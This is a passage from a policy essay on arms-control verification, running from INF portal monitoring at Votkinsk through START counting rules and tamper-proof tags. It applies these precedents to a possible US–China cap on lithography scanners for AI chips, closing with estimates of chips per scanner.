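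Iran had also renounced nuclear weapons, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and again in the JCPOA. The caps added a margin of safety to that pledge, and the deal also banned separating plutonium, keeping uranium at Fordow and enriching above 3.67 per cent. For much of what most worried the other parties, inspectors could therefore look for any sign of a banned activity as well as check quantities against a cap. Neither the United States nor China would be renouncing advanced chips, so verifying a scanner cap would depend more on the count itself.

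The Joint Commission would be hard to copy too. It could settle questions such as how to count uranium stuck in pipes because its members wanted the deal to survive, and five of its eight votes were enough to decide on access to suspicious sites. In a commission of two rivals, neither could outvote the other, so they would need to agree on the counting rules in advance or let an outsider decide.

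## Missile treaties: counting what a rival's factory produces

Unlike the Iran deal, the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited both sides' weapons and let each side inspect the other's. The two were rivals of roughly equal strength, so these treaties are the main precedent for a cap between the United States and China. However, the first inspectors they sent into each other's territory were checking a ban rather than a cap.

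### The SS-20 and its lawful lookalike

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Each country declared what it had, and inspectors checked these declarations at about 160 sites in July and August 1988. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

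The banned missiles included the SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach targets throughout Europe. The Soviet Union had made it at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The same plant assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a single warhead. The treaty did not cover the SS-25, so Votkinsk would go on sending out missiles in closed canisters. The United States wanted to be sure that none of them was an SS-20, but the second stages of the two missiles looked much alike and differed in length by only a few centimetres.

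The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live outside the plant. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Both teams could stay for 13 years, but they could not enter the plants they were watching.

### How portal monitoring worked

Portal monitoring means permanent checks on everything that leaves a factory through its agreed exits. At Votkinsk it worked as follows:

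1. The Soviet Union kept a fixed perimeter around the plant, which the inspectors could patrol. Anything large enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave through a single portal with one road and one railway line. Sensors watched two smaller exits.
2. Before a large shipment left, the plant declared it and stated that it contained nothing banned.
3. Inspectors measured the vehicle. If it was big enough to hide an SS-20, they could look inside.
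4. If the plant declared that the shipment was a larger missile, such as an SS-25, inspectors measured the canister and could use an X-ray machine to see what was in it.
5. Up to eight times a year, the plant had to open a canister so that inspectors could see and measure the missile itself.
6. Each month the team reported what had left. The two governments, and not the inspectors, decided whether this complied with the treaty.

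Inspectors ruled out most vehicles by size. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left every day, and nearly all must have been too small to hold anything the treaty limited.

The inspectors at Votkinsk checked that no SS-20s left the plant. Even one would have been a breach, so they did not need to count the SS-25s made there. It was difficult to recognise a banned missile without learning too much about the lawful one.

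The Soviet team at Magna used scales and no imaging, while the Americans gave up scales in favour of infrared sensors and an X-ray system called CargoScan. Installation took more than a year, during which inspectors relied on visual checks. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had sometimes opted for technological "overkill", though officials thought a later treaty on long-range weapons might need the equipment.

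### The X-ray dispute of 1990

CargoScan was supposed to scan every departing railcar that carried a missile, to confirm that the missile was intercontinental, according to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to how it would operate. The US inspection agency's official history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists their concerns as the storage of data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The worry about tape is understandable, because an image detailed enough to identify an SS-25 also records something about how it is built.

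The American commander at the site answered each point by citing the treaty and a December 1989 agreement that authorised the equipment. The Soviet officials disagreed, and in the first nine days of March they refused to let inspectors use CargoScan on three railcars carrying missile stages, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that it was ready. The inspectors could check those cars only by eye and by hand.

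The US secretary of state complained to his Soviet counterpart, and both governments sent delegations to Votkinsk. After five days of meetings they agreed on technical steps that met the Soviet concerns, and the machine went into operation. Richter reports no further problems. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and they already had a procedure for taking such disputes from the site to the two capitals and then to a joint commission in Geneva. Even so, one side had been able to block equipment that was on the approved list.

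A portal also reveals nothing about weapons made elsewhere. In 2014, 13 years after the INF inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that the two sides disagreed about which missile had been tested. The United States said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then deployed it on a mobile one. Russia apparently replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one, and the treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. The treaty's limit of zero could not resolve this disagreement. The United States never released its evidence to Russia or the public, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

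### START I: counting at the same gate

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) capped long-range nuclear weapons. One of its limits was 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles, which travel by road or rail. These missiles were the hardest to count. According to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), satellites could not watch a missile factory at all times or always tell which vehicles carried missiles, and the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already made.

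Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at Votkinsk let an SS-25 leave once they had identified it. They stayed on under START I, which also required them to count each one. They recorded every new missile's serial number, which went into a shared database that also listed existing missiles. The treaty also set out how to destroy missiles that left the force. The two sides could therefore keep a running total of missiles, as inspectors later did for centrifuge rotors in Iran.

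The database also listed which missiles should be at each base, because each side had to give notice when a mobile missile moved between bases. An inspector who found a missile with the wrong serial number would have had evidence of cheating without counting the rest of the force. The Soviet Union could still have built missiles in secret and hidden them in a forest, but bringing them to a declared base for maintenance or deployment would have been risky because inspectors could arrive at short notice.

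START I also limited the scope for breakout, in which a state lawfully stores spare missiles and then deploys them all at once. Each side could keep no more than 250 mobile missiles and 110 mobile launchers in storage.

The United States never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile, so it had no obvious factory to offer for Soviet monitoring in return. To persuade Moscow to accept continued monitoring at Votkinsk, Washington classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile, although it kept the missile in fixed silos, and let Soviet inspectors monitor the plant that made the first stage.

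### New START: declarations without a portal

American inspectors left the missile factory at Votkinsk as START I was about to expire in December 2009. New START, which took effect in February 2011, capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 but did not provide for the inspectors' return.

| | START I (1994–2009) | New START (2011–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile factories | Inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
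| Serial numbers in the database | Mobile intercontinental missiles | All missiles and heavy bombers under the limits |
| Main short-notice inspections | 28 a year | 18 a year |
| Warheads counted | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number declared for each missile |
| Mobile missiles in storage | No more than 250 | No separate limit |

New START relied on each side's declarations. A database listed every missile, its location and how many warheads it carried, and each side updated it when a missile moved. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to bases with missiles, submarines or bombers. On each visit, they could read serial numbers and choose one missile on which to count the warheads, each hidden under its own cover. They could also make up to eight visits a year to other places, such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges.

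New START allowed slightly more inspections per Russian site than START I, with a maximum of 0.53 a year, up from 0.47. The annual limit fell from 28 inspections to 18, but Russia had closed many sites, and the number open to inspection fell from 60 to perhaps 34. Each visit to a base could also do two jobs that had needed separate inspections before.

The loss of the portal is harder to dismiss. Woolf gives two reasons why American officials thought they could manage without it. First, after 15 years of counting, they knew the Russian force much better, and any missile hidden before START I would by then be old and probably badly maintained. Second, Russia was making only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. One inspector recalled that months could pass at Votkinsk without a missile to inspect.

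Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, considers this a false economy. He had drafted a critique of the treaty for Republican senators in 2010, so he is hardly neutral, but his figure for the cost is striking. Running the American side of both portals had cost $12.4 million a year. Without them, the United States had no independent count of new missiles. Russia also supplied the serial numbers itself, so inspectors could not be sure that it had never put the same number on two missiles. (A tag is meant to prevent that kind of copying.)

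Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

### What has stood since February 2026

New START expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. Days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

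Those six months produced no treaty. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") quoted a source as saying that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject and that Russia saw no point in proposing anything more.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits on weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. As of early December, then, no treaty limits American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's. Both can still watch by satellite, which requires no treaty, but their New START promise not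 to hide missiles from satellites has lapsed.

China was not a party to any of these treaties. It has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition at Shenzhen, though it is unclear whether the omission is significant. The last formal US–China meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. A lithography agreement would therefore require China to learn reciprocal inspection from the start, while the United States and Russia have decades of practice.

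### What counts as a warhead

The limit of 1,550 warheads depends on a counting rule. START I, for example, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so each side could count the other's missiles and multiply. Twenty missiles of a type assigned ten warheads counted as 200 warheads, even if some carried fewer.

The number of warheads START I assigned to a missile reflected how many it could carry, which flight tests helped to establish. A missile under test transmits data on its performance, including how many times it manoeuvres to release a warhead, so the treaty banned the encryption of nearly all these transmissions. Inspectors could also check up to ten missiles a year, but only to confirm that none carried more warheads than its assigned number. The owner could cover the missile's nose to avoid revealing anything else.

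New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was fairer to a country that had removed some but made the total much harder to verify. Smith points out that ten inspections a year covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the missiles, and that one overloaded missile would not prove that the whole force was over the limit.

An invented example shows how far he is right. Suppose a state with 400 missiles declares 1,500 warheads, then secretly adds 51, putting it one over the limit of 1,550. If it puts one extra warhead on each of 51 missiles, ten random inspections have about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it puts three extra on each of 17 missiles, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. An inspector who finds a missile with three extra warheads has proved that the declaration was false, but not that the state has broken the limit, because the declared total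 plus those three is only 1,503.

Smith suggested that the United States announce that it would treat any such discrepancy as a violation of the limit itself. A single missile could then prove a breach, and nobody would have to establish the total. However, honest clerical errors would also become violations.

His other objection is that the rule leaves room for breakout. A state could lawfully test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and store the rest to load quickly in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that Russia could have increased its missile warheads by a third this way, and the United States by even more. START I had limited this by counting the warheads a missile could carry. A rule based on capacity is easier to check and leaves less room for breakout, but it counts warheads toward a state's limit even if the state has not deployed them.

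A cap with no counting rule is almost impossible to verify. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define which warheads counted. Each side chose what to include in its declared total, and neither could confirm the other's figure. The limit also applied only on the last day of 2012, so neither side could break it before then.

### Substitution

States can also comply with a limit while defeating its purpose. SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, froze the number of launchers for five years from 1972 but set no limit on warheads. The United States had already begun to deploy the Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads, and the Soviet Union soon deployed multiple-warhead missiles of its own. A country that replaced 1,000 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones would have gone from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without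 adding a launcher, so even an accurate count by satellite would have shown no violation.

This is substitution, in which a state offsets a limit on one thing by getting more from something the agreement does not limit. It involves no cheating, so better inspection does not help, and the remedy is to change what the agreement counts. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, restricted weapons' characteristics as well as their number. It also required similar weapons under different limits to look different, such as bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles and bombers that could not. START I then limited warheads directly.

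Missile treaties have left some weapons unrestricted. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles but not those at sea or in the air, and New START capped deployed warheads but not stored ones. Similarly, under a cap on scanners, a chipmaker could produce more working chips with the same number of machines by running each one longer or spoiling fewer dies.

### How much cheating matters

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration's stricter standard of "effective verification" also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. Woolf finds that the two standards seemed much the same in practice. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the INF Treaty, told the Senate that it gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence"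 of detecting any militarily meaningful deployment.

Inspectors find it harder to prove a small breach of a cap than of a ban, but under this standard they also have less need to, which partly makes up for the difficulty. Suppose inspectors could miss 50 hidden warheads. If each side may have 1,550, the cheater gains about 3 per cent, and the other side still has 1,550. If both have promised to have none, the same 50 make the cheater the only side with nuclear weapons.

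Podvig and Woolf write that negotiators normally designed US–Russian treaties to withstand a significant violation and still leave the other side time to react. A government that can quickly match a rival's excess can tolerate more uncertainty about whether there is one.

Governments have not applied the standard consistently, though. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The radar could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory, so the breach had little military importance. It was easy to prove from the location alone, however, and the United States pressed the matter until the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar. (The accusation also helped the Reagan administration to defend its own missile defence programme,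 which was incompatible with the same treaty.)

START I prohibited putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say this could be called militarily significant, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to object. A new type was supposed to look different from existing ones. Because the RS-24 looked like the Topol-M, the two sides agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the RS-24's container.

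### Who decides what is adequate

These cases support an objection that *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and applies to AI. Technical evidence can show how likely a violation is to escape detection, but politicians decide how much of that risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can therefore always describe another way to cheat and call for a higher standard.

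In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Later, opponents of a complete ban argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side of the debate chose the assumptions that suited it.

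Political pressure can also add inspections that have little technical purpose. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a January 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that years of claims about Soviet cheating had made inspections politically necessary in the INF Treaty.

Daley's test case is a US–China agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance, a weaker bargain than a cap. He expects a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads each side to restrict what inspectors may see, which increases doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The first part of this circle occurred in the CargoScan dispute, and Smith's campaign against New START resembles the rest.

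The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 despite the criticisms that Smith had helped write. Baker finds that the INF, START I and New START verification systems, like the IAEA's stronger safeguards, have no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Woolf adds that without New START's database and inspections, the United States would have known much less about Russian forces.

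Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what would follow from one. Their scientists would also jointly test how well proposed checks work, using agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, and publish the remaining uncertainty. An international group of experts did something similar for nuclear tests and helped to design the verification system of a later treaty, though it took two decades. Daley argues that these steps would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement came close, but does not claim that they would end political disputes.

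This reply seems right, but it depends on small violations having small effects. American and Russian officials could tolerate some doubt because a few dozen extra warheads would not have decided a war. Daley warns that AI may be different because a lead in AI might become permanent. If so, even a modest excess of computing power could matter in a close race, and a large permitted stock would be less reassuring.

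The IAEA bases its significant quantity on the physics of a bomb, which stays the same when governments change. Scanners have no equivalent physical threshold, so the United States and China would have to agree on how large an excess counts as significant. Opponents in either country could reopen that question each time chips or AI models improved.

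## Tags: turning a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items

In 1989 Fetter and Garwin proposed that the parties to a treaty make one hard-to-copy tag for each item the treaty allows and fix it to that item. Any untagged item would be a violation, so inspectors would look for untagged items instead of trying to establish the total.

In the earlier example of 110 machines under a cap of 100, inspectors with a 50 per cent chance of finding any given machine could not prove a breach. If 100 of the machines carry tags and ten do not, the same inspectors have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one untagged machine, the same chance they would have of finding at least one of ten machines under a ban.

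### Two calculations

Fetter and Garwin's first example is a country that has illegally placed 100 untagged mobile missiles in the area where it deploys its lawful ones. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of spotting any missile within the part they search. The chance that one inspection finds a particular missile is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. Four inspections a year for two years, with 100 missiles to find, give inspectors 800 such chances:

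1 − (1 − 0.002)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

The number of lawful missiles does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same whether the treaty allows 200 or 2,000. But the chance of detection over two years falls to about 15 per cent if there are ten untagged missiles instead of 100. Fetter and Garwin were not very worried about small violations, because a hidden stock would have to be a sizable fraction of the lawful one to matter militarily.

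The other example in Fetter and Garwin's *Tags* (1990) shows why tags must be impossible to copy. They wrote the paper while negotiators were discussing limits on more than 140,000 tanks, guns and aircraft in Europe. In the example, a country is allowed 20,000 tanks and keeps 400 at each of 50 sites. It then adds 40 illegal tanks to each site and paints each one with the number of a lawful tank kept elsewhere.

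Every week, inspectors visit two sites at random and read the numbers on about 40 tanks at each, of which about 36 are lawful and four illegal. They detect the fraud only if they see the same number at both sites. Any of the four illegal tanks at one site could match any of the 36 lawful ones at the other, and the same is true in reverse. That makes 288 pairs, each with about a 1 in 20,000 chance of matching:

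2 × 4 × 36 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 1.4%

At 1.4 per cent a week, inspectors need about a year for an even chance of catching the country.

If nobody can copy the tags, inspectors need to find only one tank without a valid tag. At any site, 400 of the 440 tanks are lawful, so the chance that a tank picked at random is lawful is 400/440, or 10/11. The chance that all 40 tanks they pick are lawful is (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 2 per cent. The chance that at least one is illegal is therefore:

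1 − (10/11)⁴⁰ ≈ 98%

One visit to one site thus achieves more than weekly visits to two sites over a year. The table's top row shows Fetter and Garwin's results, and the bottom row shows the results of their method for a smaller excess.

| Illegal tanks | Copied numbers, two sites a week for a year | Tags that nobody can copy, one visit to one site |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (10 per cent) | About 50% | 98% |
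| 200 (1 per cent) | About 8% | 33% |

The 98 per cent figure assumes that the country spreads its illegal tanks evenly, but a careful cheater would concentrate them. If it put all 2,000 at ten of the 50 sites, inspectors making a single visit would have only a one in five chance of picking one of those ten. Ten visits to different sites would still catch the cheating about nine times out of ten, so tags would keep most of their advantage if inspectors made more visits.

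### What a tag has to withstand

Fetter and Garwin suggested several ways to prevent copying. One is a pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as the roughness of a metal surface. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a tag made by brushing glitter paint over a serial number. Light from different angles produces a pattern that a camera and computer can check. Another option is an electronic tag that gives a different secret number at each reading and then erases it, so a spy who recorded the exchange could not reuse the number. They also proposed a prize for anyone who managed to forge a tag. Some of this technology is already in routine use. Baker notes that the IAEA puts hard-to-copy identifiers on its seals.

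Moving a tag from one item to another must also leave a trace. This depends partly on where the tag goes. A tag on a tank's fender would be nearly useless, because the owner could move the fender from tank to tank to get each one past the inspectors. A turret is harder to swap or hide and makes up much of a tank's value, so a limit on tagged turrets is almost as good as a limit on tanks.

Missiles are harder to tag because anything permanently attached could affect their flight. Inspectors could tag the canister instead, but the owner might then swap the lawful missile for an illegal one. To prevent this, Fetter and Garwin proposed sealing the canisters and letting crews open them only at designated repair depots with monitored gates.

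Inspectors must also be able to trust the reading. If they query an electronic tag from a distance, a cheater might relay the query to a genuine tag elsewhere and send back its answer. Direct access to the tag makes this much harder, but hosts tend to prefer keeping inspectors at a distance.

Since one untagged item proves a breach, one faulty tag can lead to a false accusation. Suppose one reading in 1,000 wrongly shows a tag as invalid. Inspectors who checked 40 tanks at each of two sites every week would get about four such readings a year, even if the country had complied. A cheater could also damage tags on purpose to get inspectors used to false alarms before the illegal weapons appeared.

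Tags help only if the parties agree on what needs one. Fetter and Garwin considered a limit on troops, under which every soldier in a zone would carry an identity card with a thumbprint. If an inspector met an armed man in uniform without a card, the man's government could say he was a policeman. The treaty would have to define a soldier before a missing card could prove a violation.

The inspected side worries mainly that a tag might contain a transmitter or reveal where its weapons are. Fetter and Garwin proposed supplying twice as many tags as necessary and letting the inspected side choose half to take apart. Cost was a smaller problem. Even at $15,000 each, tags for all the weapons under discussion in Europe would have cost about $2 billion, at a time when military forces cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

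### Hidden stocks and lawful cover

Tags cannot reveal a weapon that inspectors never see. If the country in the tank example kept its 2,000 illegal tanks in secret warehouses, the chance of finding one at a declared site would be zero, however good the tags were.

Tags can keep the hidden stock separate from the lawful one. With tag readers at the gates of declared factories and repair depots, an untagged missile could not go in for maintenance. The cheater would need a second, secret system to build, store and repair its illegal weapons, which would cost more and involve more people who might talk.

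However, tags would not remove the cover that lawful weapons provide. Troops could train openly on tagged tanks and later drive identical untagged ones.

Fetter and Garwin also doubted that an inspector would ever find an untagged weapon, because a government that knew one was on a site would delay or refuse the inspection. The 98 per cent figure is therefore best understood as the risk a cheater would run by letting inspectors in, not as a forecast of how often inspectors would catch cheaters. A refusal would be suspicious, but tags might make it harder to act on, because other governments could come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating.

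They also cautioned that tags were a technical fix, and that negotiators could argue endlessly over the details when their real disagreement lay elsewhere.

### The Buddy Tag

Many of the objections to tags come from attaching them. Jordan, in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (1991), listed the concerns. A tag might interfere with a missile or help an enemy target it. If inspectors kept meeting the same tag at a repair depot, they would learn that the missile was unreliable. Jordan worked at Sandia, which was developing a tag that stays near the item without touching it. The scheme works as follows:

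1. Each side gives the other one Buddy Tag for every item the treaty allows.
2. The host keeps a tag on the same site as each item, but any tag can stand for any item.
3. When inspectors announce a visit to a site, the host must stop moving items and tags.
4. On arrival, inspectors check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it has not moved since the announcement.
5. If the site has more items than valid tags, the host has broken the treaty.

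The motion sensor is essential because without it the host could bring in spare tags from other sites before the inspectors arrived. It also has to ignore ordinary vibration. Jordan's team drove a 27-tonne lorry over a speed bump about a metre from the sensor and recorded a locomotive passing at 72 km/h less than four metres away. After filtering, an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity still stood out clearly from both. The results were promising, but Sandia had not yet asked anyone to try to defeat a complete tag.

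Sandia returned to the idea with Princeton University in 2015, this time for nuclear warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) describes a state that declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. Suppose it keeps 30 at each site. If it divides its 50 tags equally, an inspection of either site will find five untagged warheads. If it puts 30 tags at one site and 20 at the other, inspectors who choose a site at random have an even chance of finding the ten untagged warheads.

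The number of tags also determines what an inspection can prove. *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements* (Brotz, DeLand and colleagues, 2015) proposes issuing as many tags as the treaty allows. The project's final report, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017), instead proposes issuing as many as the state declares. Suppose the limit is 50 and a state has 50 warheads but declares 45. It is within the limit, and with 50 tags it could tag every warhead. With 45 tags, five would be untagged, and inspectors who found one could prove that the declaration was false.

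The 2017 prototype was designed to raise an alarm if someone moved it more than a metre and to stay silent for movements under 75 cm, distances the team admitted were somewhat arbitrary. One reviewer warned that a host might move the tag slightly, turn it round and move it again, so that the recorded movements cancelled out. The motion sensor cost several thousand dollars and the metal case about as much, which would be too expensive for a treaty that needed thousands of tags. *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* describes a later prototype, built around a simple microcontroller and tested indoors and outdoors.

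Critics of the Buddy Tag repeatedly pointed out that a host could hide real warheads and put mock-ups in their place. The basic version cannot detect this because inspectors only look at the items from a distance. Seals or spot checks with radiation detectors would help, but they would make inspections more intrusive.

Warheads are also small. Inspectors looking for a hidden missile can ignore any building too small to hold one, but a warhead fits in far more places and is easier to smuggle out before they arrive. DeLand and colleagues said it was essential to monitor the site's perimeter during this period, but their project did not cover how to do it.

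Another objection was that Buddy Tags add little to an ordinary declaration that inspectors can check. The team replied that a count at one site may match that site's declaration without showing anything about the national total, whereas a tag is evidence that the item belongs to the permitted stock. Tags might even work without a list of where everything is, an advantage for governments that fear, as Iran does, that an inventory could help an attacker choose targets. Inspectors would need wide access to make up for the missing list.

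No treaty has used Buddy Tags. The 2017 report recommended computer simulations, a live exercise and a search for ways to cheat before anyone relied on the tags.

### Tags that report where they are

A tag could also broadcast its position, which would reduce the need for visits. Fetter and Garwin warned that an enemy could use the signal to target the weapon. The host could be allowed to switch the tags off in a crisis, but doing so might look like preparation for war. Fetter and Garwin suggested that each tag transmit at random about once every ten days. If the weapons moved daily, the other side would know the locations of only a tenth of them at any time.

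Satellite navigation has since made such tags cheap. Kühn and two colleagues revived the idea in *Remote Monitoring* (2023) in response to the crisis in Europe, but to verify where missiles are rather than how many exist. NATO, for example, might want to know that certain Russian missiles are not west of the Ural Mountains. A tag on each launcher could report only whether the launcher was west of the Urals, perhaps after a few hours' delay. Commercial trackers that could do this cost a few hundred dollars.

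The permitted number of launchers in the forbidden area is zero, so one reliable report of a launcher there would prove a breach. But an untagged launcher sends no report, so the scheme would show only where the declared launchers were, and someone would still have to look for undeclared ones. Fetter and Garwin had proposed comparing the tags' records with satellite photographs. If a photograph showed a missile at a place and time that no tag had recorded, the missile would be illegal, unless a tag had recorded the wrong position.

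### Painted codes and sealed records

More recent proposals would use fewer inspectors or none. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, suggest putting unique markings on mobile launchers and bombers for satellites to read. These painted numbers are the simplest kind of tag, and are as easy to copy as the numbers on the tanks. However, the weekly chance of 1.4 per cent was so low because inspectors saw only a few tanks at a time. If satellites could read every number on the same day, all the duplicates would show up. But the owner would have to bring the launchers into the open, and could leave the illegal ones under cover. Morić and Korda accept that satellites alone would leave some uncertainty, but argue that such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than one with inspections.

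*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) replaces the physical tag with an encrypted record called a "Warhead Passport". Fetter and Garwin imagined a neutral judge who held a secret list and answered only yes or no when asked whether a given tank was allowed in a given zone. Perry's system uses cryptography instead of a judge. Whenever a warhead moves or changes status, its owner sends the other side a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents the owner cannot change later but can reveal if challenged. The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the change obeys the treaty's rules without revealing what it was. The system combines American and Russian encryption standards, so neither country has to rely entirely on the other's.

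A team from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a US research institute, demonstrated an early version in December 2022 with US State Department funding (Brown 2023, *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*).

The proofs show that a country's records are consistent with the rules, but not that the records match its warheads. Perry argues that each government already has strong reasons to keep an accurate database, because a false one could lead it to lose track of its own weapons. The argument is plausible for the main stockpile but less reassuring if a government deliberately left out ten warheads, because every proof would still be valid.

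## What a lithography cap would have to count

The parties have to agree on what they are counting before anyone can tag a permitted item or record it. A US–China agreement on lithography could limit at least five things: scanners, exposures, wafers, finished chips, or the total computing power of those chips. Scanners are the easiest to count, because China has only several hundred of the kind that matters. Computing power is closest to what would worry the two governments. A factory can get more computing power from the same machines by improving any step from scanner to chip.

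### From one scanner to working chips

The American Enterprise Institute published figures in April 2026 that allow a rough conversion. The institute argues for tighter export controls on China, so it has an interest in showing that older scanners can do a lot, but its main inputs come from ASML and the trade press.

A common immersion scanner prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the slower rate, 275 × 8,760 hours gives the theoretical ceiling of about 2.4 million exposures a year. If a 7 nm wafer takes 80 lithography steps and the 12 most difficult need two to four exposures each, the total is between:

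68 + (12 × 2) = 92 exposures

68 + (12 × 4) = 116 exposures

One scanner could therefore finish about 21,000 to 26,000 wafers a year at most. Getting from there to working chips takes four more assumptions:

- The scanner runs for 60 to 90 per cent of the year.
- Each die measures 600 square millimetres, which is large, as AI chips tend to be. About 90 of them fit on a 300 mm wafer once the incomplete ones at the edge are left out.
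- Between 20 and 60 per cent of the dies work. The institute gives 20 per cent as a low estimate for SMIC's 5 nm process, so it is probably pessimistic for 7 nm. The 60 per cent is a guess.
- One scanner prints every layer.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers printed per hour | 275 | 330 |
| Share of the year in use | 60% | 90% |
| Exposures a year | 1.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Exposures per finished wafer | 116 | 92 |
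| Finished wafers a year | 12,500 | 28,300 |
| Dies per wafer | 90 | 90 |
| Share of dies that work | 20% | 60% |
| Working chips a year | 224,000 | 1.5 million |

The high case is almost seven times the low one. The largest factor is yield, the share of dies that work, which alone triples the result. The difference in running time raises it by half, and the differences in exposures per wafer and machine speed each raise it by 20 to 26 per cent.

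The last assumption is the least realistic, because factories print the coarser layers on simpler machines. If an immersion scanner printed only the twelve difficult layers, each wafer would need 24 to 48 exposures from it. One scanner could then process about two and a half to four times as many wafers, and the high case would approach six million chips a year. The true figure lies in between, since some of the other layers probably need an immersion scanner too.

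### Is "several million" wafers right?

Chinese companies probably bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that these could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. Its own figures give a lower total of 1.9 to 2.4 million wafers a year, based on 90 machines making 2.4 million exposures each, or about 217 million in all. A faster rate of 330 exposures an hour raises the maximum to 2.8 million wafers, and running the slower machines for only 60 per cent of the year lowers the minimum to 1.1 million.

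The institute's estimate of "several million" may well be right, but it depends on an unstated assumption that other machines print the coarser layers. If the 90 scanners printed only the twelve difficult layers, they could handle 4.5 to 9 million wafers at the theoretical ceiling.

On the assumptions in the table, between one and seven scanners could print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei reportedly targeted for 2026. China has several hundred scanners, which is awkward for anyone designing a cap. Scanners are evidently not the only thing holding back Chinese AI chips. The institute names memory and packaging as the other two bottlenecks, and Chinese factories also need their scanners for ordinary chips.

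A cap set near the size of today's fleet would do little to restrict AI chip production. A state could move ten scanners from making car chips to making AI chips without adding any machines. If it could obtain enough memory and packaging, its output of AI chips might more than double.

### What each unit misses

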